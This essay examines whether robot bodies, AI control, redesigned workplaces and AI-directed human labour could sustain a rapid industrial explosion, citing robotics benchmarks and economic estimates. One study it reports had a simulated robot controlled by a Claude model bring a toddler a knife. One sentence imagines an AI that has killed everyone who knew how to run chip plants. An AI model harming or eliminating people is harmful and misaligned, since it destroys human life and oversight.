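People who expect capable robots soon can reasonably reply that the AI of 2009 or 2015 was weak, so the years it took to develop driverless cars may be a poor guide to what happens once AI matches human thinking. Cotra thinks cognitive ability was the main bottleneck for driverless cars and is now the main one for humanoid robots. A teenager learns to drive in weeks. An AI that learned as efficiently could have skipped most of Waymo's first decade, and once one copy could drive, every copy could have.

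Sceptics can point out that Starship's robots worked and still spread slowly, but that history is a better guide to ordinary markets than to an economy in the middle of an industrial explosion. Delivering lunch is worth little. If AI made physical labour the scarcest input in the economy, a robot that could do it would earn far more, and its owners could afford a lot of repairs. Ukraine's army, which needed ground robots urgently and faced few regulatory obstacles, more than quadrupled its monthly ground-robot missions in ten months, although people drove the robots.

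Waymo's progress was slowest when it was removing the last failures. Lee recalls that ten years ago its software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If it took all ten years, the failure rate halved about every 18 months. At that pace, Figure's Helix 2.5 would need about eight years to cut its failure rate on household chores from 44% to 1%. If stronger AI made the failure rate halve every six months, Helix would need less than three years. Driverless cars show that the last failures can take many years to remove, but we can't tell from them how fast a much better AI would do it.

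Even a perfect robot would have to prove itself, and this takes time that intelligence can only partly save. If a machine does a job $3N$ times without a failure, an observer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in $N$, because

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{3N} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that a new driving system was at least that safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which is more than all the driverless miles in Waymo's comparison. A bigger fleet would drive those miles sooner, and simulation could supply some of the evidence. But every major software change makes the earlier miles less relevant, so if an AI improved every month, its safety record would keep going out of date.

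Factory work is much quicker to test than driving. To show that a robot fails at fewer than one in 1,000 one-minute tasks, an engineer needs 3,000 successes in a row, which takes 50 hours. If the robot works behind a fence and a failure means only a scrapped part, a firm can start using it before the test is finished. Driverless cars therefore overstate how long a self-expanding industrial economy would have to wait for permission and proof of reliability. They also understate the problem of repair, because Waymo could start with cars from an industry that had spent a century making them durable, while humanoid robots have no such history. If a humanoid's elbow motor wears out after a week, as in an example of Lee's, the robot will not be worth buying, however good its software is.

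## Whether the limit lies in intelligence or in bodies

An advanced AI could shorten the delays between demonstration and deployment more if robots fail mainly because of their controllers than if they fail mainly because of their bodies. New software could reach many existing robots within days, while new bodies have to be designed, tested and manufactured, even if an AI does the designing.

### From remote jobs to robots

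Binder expects an AI that could do every remote job to be able to operate robots too. This step is stronger than it looks, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. Remote operators help 1X's home robot with chores, and others drive Ukraine's supply vehicles. An AI that could do every remote job could by definition replace these operators, and should be able to do about as much with the same machines.

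But this also shows that Binder's definition of human-level AI is strict. An AI might do the work of lawyers, programmers and accountants for years before it could do the work of a teleoperator. Many people would call that AI human-level, and Binder's argument gives no estimate of how long robots would lag behind it.

Binder also holds that suitable bodies exist or would be fairly easy to build. He points out that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for more than half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. He mentions amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. He argues that robot hands are already better than these hooks, so a good enough mind should be able to do a lot with them. But an amputee still feels the pull of the cable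 and often has a second hand.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra, who also sees intelligence as the main bottleneck, wanted to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, robot hands may be poor simply because buyers have little reason to pay for a superb hand that no controller can use. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, Binder is too optimistic about robot bodies.

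### What a human hand can do

Lee compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Lee also doubts that conventional manufacturing can produce anything that heals as a cut finger does. Still, aeroplanes transformed transport without these abilities, and an automated economy could likewise use machines that do the work of hands without resembling them. Those machines would have to be durable, however, and a better controller can help only a little with durability, for instance by not gripping harder than necessary.

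In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks concentrates on touch. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed by anaesthetic, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

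A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object that has begun to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before it falls. Brooks reports that no one has made jointed robot fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Most robots still use suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

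The match videos are useful evidence because the woman's mind was the same in both. She kept the feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, so a robot without any sense of touch would be worse off. But she still lit the match, presumably with little practice using numb fingertips. A lack of touch may therefore make some jobs slower and more expensive without making them impossible.

A reader put a similar point to Brooks, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. His example was reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects without seeing them, and pulling out the right one. Vision from outside the bag can't replace touch there, although a small camera in the gripper might.

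Brooks also thinks full-sized walking robots are unsafe to stand near, and he advises people to keep three metres away. Doubling a humanoid's height while keeping its proportions gives it eight times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Better control would make falls rarer, but a heavy robot that loses power will still fall. This risk matters much more for a robot that has to lift someone out of bed than for one behind a factory fence. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about walking robots.

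### A person at the controls

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, can help separate the two explanations. If a person can do a job through the robot, the body is good enough for that job, and the robot's failures on its own must come from its controller. A failure under human control is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the body, delayed video or a clumsy joystick.

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of this test. They gave language models control of a wheeled robot without arms and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot had to find the right package, notice that the recipient had moved, wait for confirmation of the pick-up, and plan a route in short stages. Three people steered the same robot through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. They completed 95% of the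 tasks on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%.

The robot's body can explain hardly any of that gap. Of the three people, one failed to wait for confirmation, and none failed any other task. No model ever detected that the recipient had moved. But Butter-Bench excludes manipulation by design, so it doesn't settle whether robot hands are a limit.

Testing whether robot hands are the limit would require timing the same chores done by a person with bare hands, by that person controlling a robot, and by the robot on its own. Suppose clearing a table takes one minute, four minutes and ten minutes respectively. A controller as good as the person could then save six of the robot's nine extra minutes, and the other three would come from the body, the interface or both. Epoch AI's finding that robots take three to ten times as long as people compares robots working on their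 own with people using their bare hands. Timing the same people on the same chores as they control the robot would do more to settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee than another autonomous demonstration.

Judging robot bodies by current teleoperation would underestimate what many of them can do. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, says the people who steer robots to collect training data usually lack force feedback at the wrist, fine control of individual fingers, and a sense of touch. He guesses that they can position the robot's hands to within about one to three centimetres. These limits don't matter much for folding towels and T-shirts, because the operator can see whether the grip is good. That may be one reason robots have advanced further with laundry than with most chores.

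Robots that only imitate teleoperators have these limits too, because, as Holson points out, they can do no better than the demonstrations. A successful demonstration under human control lasts minutes, so it is not evidence against Lee's point about durability.

### Language models in control

Programming a robot is also a remote job, and language models have improved at it very quickly. For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and programmed four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team that could use Claude took about three hours and the other took about six. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone, and it finished the same four tasks in less than ten minutes.

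Claude still couldn't program the robot to nudge the ball back with any precision. People had done this after some practice by steering the robot themselves, so the robot's body was capable of it.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's success depends heavily on how it controls the robot. When language models moved a simulated arm directly, step by step, the best of them completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. They did far better when a robot foundation model proposed movements for them to accept or change. But on familiar tasks, every language model did worse than the robot model alone, because the language models overrode good suggestions. On three new tasks that the robot model could never do alone, the strongest language models had some successes.

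Much of the difficulty with direct control was knowing where things were. When Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the distance to whatever it pointed at, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 85% to 96% in simulation for an unmodified Claude agent that received exact scene information from the simulator. The set-ups differ in other ways, but both results support Binder's view because the arms could do the tasks once the model knew where to move them.

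Speed is a harder problem for legged robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the models produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while the models worked out each move. Even then, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. But a large model can write a program that reacts quickly, or leave balance and joint movements to a smaller controller. Several models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds.

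In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was unexpectedly good with robot arms. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects this to the model's spatial reasoning. OpenAI had shown it designing a house, a circuit board and a car transmission in 3D modelling software, and people wondered whether the skill would carry over to robots. An OpenAI employee then had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. The arm cost about $150, and Astra had no special robot training, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Binder's argument predicts this result, since he expects remote jobs such as 3D design to teach an AI about the physical world.

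Astra was much less reliable when the fit was tight. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but got a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. In both tasks, it chose where the gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements.

The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. With 480 trials, chance can't explain a difference of more than 20 points. The benchmark stayed the same, so the robots could have succeeded at least twice as often as they did under GPT-6 Astra if a better model had controlled them.

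Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar jump across five robotics benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now rank first and second in its index, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground projects that, if the pace since September holds, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, especially when two or three model releases account for much of the gain.

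These systems are still slow and expensive. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that in one test of picking out the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional robot software, but each attempt cost about $5. That would pay for 20 minutes of a person's work at $15 an hour.

If cost and delay fall, skill could spread very fast. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, points out that engineers currently do a lot of work to customise a robot's intelligence to each type of body. A language model in a data centre could instead operate any robot with an internet connection, from a car to a factory arm, without changing its hardware. That would multiply the uses of existing robots, although a factory arm still couldn't climb a ladder.

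### What is left of Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find reasoning hard because they are not very good at it, and don't notice how difficult it is to pick up a cup.

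If the paradox still held in full, an AI could surpass people at every kind of desk work and remain physically helpless. Results from November 2026 suggest that about half of it no longer holds. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor.

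The models had no trouble with mobility, at least in simulation, where they all walked the robot to its goal every time in the navigation task. They did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Lee similarly says that dancing is easier for a robot than picking something up without crushing it. Figure's humanoids have loaded a real dishwasher using a specially trained model, so the failures don't show that no robot body can do it.

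Other tests found much the same remaining difficulty. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in the simulated RoboColiseum benchmark, language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse than one of them at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. Once instructed to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The hands were adequate, and a language model could surely have explained in words how to lift a pot, but this one did not apply that knowledge until it was given the extra instruction.

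This kind of lapse can be dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often models would fail in ordinary use. Still, the results give reason to doubt that competence in text automatically carries over to controlling a robot.

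Holson has proposed 15 challenges for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old can do, in effect updating Moravec's comparison. One is to hang up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Another is for the robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Moravec's paradox still holds most strongly for tasks like these, which combine touch, soft or sticky materials and changes of plan.

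### Nobody has recorded touch

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but there is no comparable supply of data on the forces in a hand fastening a button. Brooks argues that the problem goes beyond a shortage of recordings. Speech recognition worked partly because telephone engineers had already discovered which parts of a sound a listener needs, and image recognition could similarly build on cameras and research into animal vision. Nobody has developed a standard way to record touch, transmit it and play it back, so engineers don't yet know which parts of it to record.

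He therefore expects that companies training robots on ordinary video of people's hands will fail. In 2025 he named Figure and Tesla as examples, and wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Some later results count against Brooks. Pretraining on human behaviour greatly improved Figure's results in unfamiliar homes, and enabled CogACT2 to unscrew about half of the bottle caps it tried. But the towels and toys in Figure's tests can be handled with little sense of touch, and opening half of all bottles is far below human ability. Brooks also admits he was surprised that language models mastered language without any experience of the world it describes, and progress in dexterity could surprise him in the same way.

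Brooks's objection is also narrower than the title of his essay suggests. When a reader proposed other sensors, such as infrared, ultrasound and accelerometers, he replied that he had nothing against them and was only saying that ordinary cameras would not be enough. Driverless cars similarly made up for the weaknesses of cameras with lidar and radar. A gripper that measured slip with a tiny camera behind a soft pad wouldn't need 17,000 receptors.

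Data from real robots is also slow to collect, because robots can only practice in real time. Collecting it faster requires more robots, and few customers will buy robots that are still learning.

But a comparison with children suggests that the amount of data isn't the main problem. An eight-year-old has been awake for about 40,000 hours. Figure adds more than that to its dataset of human behaviour every day, yet its robots can't do most of what an eight-year-old can. The recordings may lack something essential, as Brooks thinks, or the models may learn from them very inefficiently, which would fit Cotra's view that intelligence is the main shortage. Moravec's explanation suggests that the child may instead start with an evolutionary inheritance that no recording of daily life can replace.

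### Would a better AI need less data?

People who expect capable robots soon can reply that an advanced AI would learn much faster from the same experience, and there are already some signs of this. In the humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra had five practice attempts per task and no demonstrations, whereas developers fine-tune models for the RoboTwin benchmark on at least 50 demonstrations per task. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, showed GPT-6 Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the model did it with a robot arm on the first attempt, though 机器之心 reports only that one success. In effect, such models use what they have learned from text, pictures and code in place of robot data.

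Learning by physical experiment has gone less well. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an AI has to work out how to build structures from blocks with a simulated robot. Models such as GPT 5.2 got some blocks into place but failed the hard tasks, which required them to form and test hypotheses. Berman and colleagues had a similar result when models planned a robot's whole route in advance from a map. A few practice runs helped on an easy course, but even 20 did not help on a hard one. These results show that fast learning in text did not guarantee fast learning with a body, though the models tested all came before Astra, so the results may already be out of date.

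The other reply is that AI could build better simulators, where a thousand copies of a robot can practise at once. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* covers a project that trained a small language model in simulation to write robot-control code. The model then succeeded 76% of the time on a real arm. Advanced AI could also do the tedious work of building the simulations. 机器之心 reports that one researcher gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot, and the model reconstructed the scene in a physics simulator, including estimates of physical properties. On Anthropic's Drone-Bench, however, scene reconstruction was the one subtask of five where models in mid-2026 remained far below the baseline, reaching about 47% of it.

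More computing power can give a robot more simulated practice, but that practice won't fix failures caused by differences between the simulator and the world. If those differences cause 10% of attempts to fail, no amount of simulated practice will raise the real success rate above 90%. Engineers can vary the simulated friction and weight so that the robot learns to cope with a range of values, but they have to know roughly what the range is. An AI can't deduce how much a particular drawer sticks, but it can find out by pulling the drawer once if the robot can feel the resistance.

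Better AI would therefore probably help most with jobs that depend on seeing and planning, and least with those that depend on touch, where engineers have few measurements to check a simulator against. A fleet of robots with good touch sensors could change this quickly. If 2,000 of them worked 20 hours a day, they would record 40,000 hours of contact every day, as many hours as an eight-year-old has been awake. An AI that learned as efficiently as a child would soon have all the experience it needed. But the robots would need hands that could feel and that survived constant use, and the shortage of such hands is part of the reason data on the most delicate work is scarce.

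## Redesigned workplaces and people directed by AI

An employer can get physical work done without a dexterous robot by changing the workplace until the job no longer takes dexterity, or by hiring people and letting an AI tell them what to do.

### Taking the dexterity out of the job

Binder argues that production requires dexterity today because engineers designed every process around workers with hands. A drill has a handle and a trigger so that a person can use it, but a factory could bolt the drill onto a robot arm. He compares this to AI programming agents, which write software without typing on a keyboard.

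Container ports show how far redesigning a workplace can reduce its need for dexterous work. Dockworkers used to carry sacks and barrels off ships by hand. Containers have standard fittings at their corners, so a crane can lift them whatever is inside, and at some ports driverless vehicles take them away. But dockworkers still secure containers on the ships, and people still pack and unpack most of them. Much of the dexterous work moved from the quay to warehouses. Mines with self-driving haul trucks have made a similar change. The company owns the roads, so it can map them, keep them smooth and control the other traffic.

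Some factories have run with almost no workers for decades. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc opened a fully automated line in 2001, and by 2003 its plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. But the plant handled only one stage of production. People elsewhere still mined the metal, put up the buildings and programmed the finished robots for each customer, so this was not the start of an industrial explosion.

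Xiaomi's phone factory in China makes about 10 million phones a year. According to New Atlas, the company says machines carry out all the "key processes", but SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation across the whole production line at 81%. The remaining workers mostly supervise and maintain the machines. If that meant machines did 81% of the labour, the same staff could make about five times as many phones as without automation. But the figure may count production steps rather than hours of work, and the people who make the phones' components work elsewhere.

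Hansen (2026) reports in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* that cars at the plant go through many steps without a person in sight, but people still have crucial roles. In May 2026 the plant was preparing to add a second shift of workers.

Siemens' *Lights-out factory* explains that a factory can easily run without people if it makes one standard product on a fixed schedule, but that this gets harder as products become more complex and varied. Binder's forecast fits the easy case quite well, because an economy mainly trying to expand would want huge numbers of identical motors, solar panels and robot arms, and would not need 40 kinds of car seat.

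National figures show slower change than the best factories do. China's manufacturing workforce fell by about a quarter, from 115 million in 2013 to under 85 million in 2025, according to Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories*. Some of those jobs presumably moved to cheaper countries.

Maintenance is hard to eliminate through redesign, because a machine that does the same job all day can still break in many ways. Engineers could build new machines from modules that a robot can pull out and replace, which would turn many repairs into one standard movement. Somebody would still have to repair the faulty module or make a new one, but they could do that at a well-equipped bench.

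### Work that is hard to redesign

Redesigning a workplace pays off most where the same task is done often in the same place. Suppose preparing a place for a machine to work alone costs $50,000, and the machine then saves $5 per task. The investment pays for itself after 10,000 tasks, which takes about a week at a factory station that does one task a minute. The same investment in a telephone pole that needs a repair every ten years would take a thousand years to pay for itself, even if the machine saved $500 per repair.

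Lee's examples of scattered work include logging, replacing fibre-optic cables on telephone poles, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines, hire people for the rest, and then expand the whole system. He therefore watches the number of humanoid robots in particular. If robotics advanced quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work behind AI, from chip-making to power supply.

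Construction can be partly redesigned. Builders can make walls and bathrooms in a factory and assemble them on site, but they still have to dig foundations in whatever ground is there and connect the building to water and power. Wiring is awkward because cables bend. Designers of new equipment can replace loose cables with rigid connectors, but this doesn't help an electrician in a 60-year-old house.

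Old equipment would matter less once rapid growth was under way. If an economy doubled its stock of buildings and machines every year, the original stock would make up about 3% of the total after five years ($1/2^5$). Nearly all the rest could be designed for robots. At the start, though, all the equipment is old, including the mines and power lines that the new factories would depend on.

People would therefore have to build most of the first prepared sites. Binder accepts that the factories and machines for automated production do not yet exist. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for construction workers, and thinks factory employment could plausibly rise during the boom. Higher wages can move builders from houses to robot factories within months, but training more builders takes longer. An AI that could enable an office worker to do passable electrical work would be especially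 valuable at this stage.

### A tenfold gain from human workers

In their analysis of the industrial explosion for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to be the first stage, before fully automated robot factories. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just carry a phone, and an AI would watch what they did and advise them in real time. It could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. This requires only cognitive progress, so Davidson and Hadshar think it could in principle spread quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

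They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, from three separate gains:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and AI might take people beyond that |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
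| More manual workers | About 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work |

Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round to ten. They describe the whole analysis as rough.

Multiplying the gains assumes they are independent, but some firms are probably more productive because they employ better workers or own better machines. Doubling the manual workforce may also be difficult, especially in poorer countries, where most people already do physical work. And some former office workers would rather live on savings or benefits than do manual work.

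Equipment is another limit. A perfectly directed worker can't get more steel out of a furnace that is already running at full capacity. A standard economic model describes output as

$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$$

where $K$ is equipment, $L$ is labour adjusted for its quality, and $A$ is how efficiently firms combine them. If twice as many workers are each twice as productive, $L$ rises fourfold. With $A$ three times as high and no new equipment, output rises by a factor of $3 \times 4^{0.6}$, or about 7. With workers 1.5 times as productive, firms 1.7 times as productive and half as many workers again, the factor is only about 2.8. That would still be extraordinary, since an economy that grew 2.8-fold in five years would be growing by about 23% a year.

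The gain could also be larger than Davidson and Hadshar assume. They mention one study, which measured performance in dollars, where people three standard deviations above the median were 25 times as productive. If an AI could bring ordinary workers close to that level, their assumed doubling would be far too low. But the gap may reflect differences in people's jobs and equipment, which advice through an earpiece would not change.

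Forethought also acknowledges that higher productivity might come with less freedom for workers. Working for an AI that corrects every movement would be unpleasant, and workers might resist even if the pay were good.

### Trials with step-by-step guidance

Experiments have mostly tested a weaker version of this idea. Many use augmented reality, which displays instructions in or over the worker's view of the job, usually through a headset. The instructions often follow a fixed script, so these experiments show how well people work under step-by-step direction, but give little evidence of how well an AI could direct them.

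In *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays*, Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso (2025) had 23 apprentices repair damaged car windscreens using instructions on either a headset or a smartphone. The headset group took 49 minutes on average and the smartphone group 48, but the headset group did better work. When the apprentices repeated the job four weeks later, the headset group took 35 minutes and the smartphone group 40, and the difference in quality had disappeared.

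Beginners gained more in a test where 20 novices replaced seals on water pumps. Augmented reality cut their time by 30% and roughly halved their errors, according to *Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0*. In an experiment by Bohné and colleagues (2025), however, visual guidance cut task time by 31%, but people made significantly more errors.

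Experienced workers have less to gain from augmented reality guidance. *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* reports that 50 apprentices who regularly did similar repairs fixed industrial robots faster with paper instructions than with augmented reality. The apprentices already knew most of what the augmented reality instructions covered. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) found that, among people assembling surgical instruments, the benefit went to those who had used the instrument sets fewer than four times.

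*New workers or new tasks* tested 34 professional naval maintenance workers on 3,128 small tasks. Guidance through a headset saved the most time when workers were inexperienced or switched between types of task. The researchers recommend ordinary written instructions for people who will later have to work without the headset, so some of the time savings may disappear once the headset is gone.

These results fit the third part of the tenfold estimate better than the first. Guidance could help former office workers become useful quickly, because they would be beginners. It is less likely to double the output of people who already know their jobs. A 30% cut in time means about 43% more work per hour, and the windscreen group's second-round advantage amounts to only 15%. An AI that also reorganised the work might achieve more, but these experiments did not test that.

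Headsets are also still rarely used at large scale. Chinichian and Palm (2026) review the evidence in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* and find that most estimates of the benefits come from small laboratory studies. Practical problems include software that often loses track of where the worker is in a large factory, and displayed instructions that can distract workers from hazards around them.

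### Trials with AI guidance

Medical scanning is a closer test because an AI can analyze the image and guide the user's hand in real time. In a 240-patient trial reported in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, both an expert and an AI-guided novice scanned each patient's heart. Cardiologists who didn't know who had made each scan reached similar assessments from both.

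Results were worse in rural and remote communities. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* reports that non-specialists with AI guidance got usable images 72% of the time from one position on the chest and 55% from another, and that they improved after their first ten scans. In a test of abdominal scanning, *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit* found that novices took 85 seconds with AI help and 53 without it, and that the help didn't improve their images. The effect of this general kind of guidance evidently ranges from bringing beginners close to expert performance to hindering them.

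The largest test in laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group had completed the core series of procedures, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. However, the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps.

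Only nine people finished, so the trial can't rule out a large effect on completion in either direction. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on on-screen tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The difference may be partly because written advice is a poor way to teach hand movements. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

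The participants also had to decide what to ask and when, and to describe or photograph what they had done. The AI that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would watch continuously and point out mistakes. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, built something much closer to this for a Harvard cleanroom where researchers make tiny devices on silicon wafers. The user wears goggles with cameras, and several AI agents track which step the user has reached, give the next instruction and warn of errors. The system detected the error when someone set a machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds.

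Novices with the goggles completed an etching procedure about as productively as a typical experienced user. In another procedure, they coated a wafer with a film of the right thickness on their first attempt, while novices who had only the manual could not finish properly. The developers tested their own system on a few procedures in one cleanroom, but their results suggest that the disappointing laboratory trial reflects the limits of 2025 chatbots more than the limits of directing people.

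### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use in their work but have never put into words. Lee illustrates it by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings on a particular machine prevent a certain problem.

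Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work out what was missing by trial and error.

Lin and colleagues' system supports her first reply. Before guiding novices, it recorded what experts saw as they worked, and sometimes their hand and eye movements, and matched the recordings to each step. It also stored the sort of detail Lee has in mind about individual machines, such as the measured strength of the lamp in one of Harvard's exposure tools. But someone has to make the recordings while the experts are still there, and a camera can't capture how a loose part feels.

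Some evidence supports her second reply too. Lin and colleagues' system found the right settings for a coating after two measurements, compared with 12 without it. Chip-making gives slower feedback. Suppose a bad setting shows up only when engineers test the finished chip, three months after the wafer entered the plant. An AI could then make only four successive corrections a year, however fast it reasoned. It could try many settings at once, but only if it had enough machines and wafers.

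Lee's example is more extreme than the case of economic growth, in which the experts would still be around. They could wear the goggles for a few years and answer questions. Tacit knowledge would then mainly slow the spread of production to new places, as it already does. Lee suspects it may be the main obstacle to making more advanced chips in America. Tacit knowledge would matter much more to an AI that had killed everyone who knew how to run the machines.

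### What is left over

Together, the two routes cover a great deal of physical work. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Work | Redesigning the workplace | People directed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making standard parts and machines | Covers nearly all of it | Useful for maintenance |
| Moving goods in ports, mines and warehouses | Covers most of it | Useful for packing, securing loads and repairs |
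| Building new factories | Covers the parts that builders can make elsewhere | Covers most of the rest, if there are enough people |
| Repairing and rewiring old equipment | Helps little until someone replaces it | Covers most of it |
| Maintaining remote mines and power lines | Rarely worth the cost | Possible, but people must travel or live there |
| Working inside a melted reactor | Slow and expensive | Impossible, because the radiation would kill them |

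People directed by AI can work in disordered places, but their number is limited. If they could do at most ten times as much construction and repair as people do now, an economy that doubled every year and needed this work to keep pace would reach that limit in three to four years, since a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings. After that, robots would have to do the work in places nobody had prepared for them, or new buildings and machines would have to need much less of it.

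## How fast robots could be manufactured

An economy that doubled every year would soon need robots to replace people working under AI direction. Their ability to do so depends partly on how quickly factories can build them. Even if a company released software tomorrow that could control any robot as well as a person can, most of the robots needed would not exist yet.

### What factories make now

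The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 total. Counts vary widely by source. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted 22,000 and another research firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

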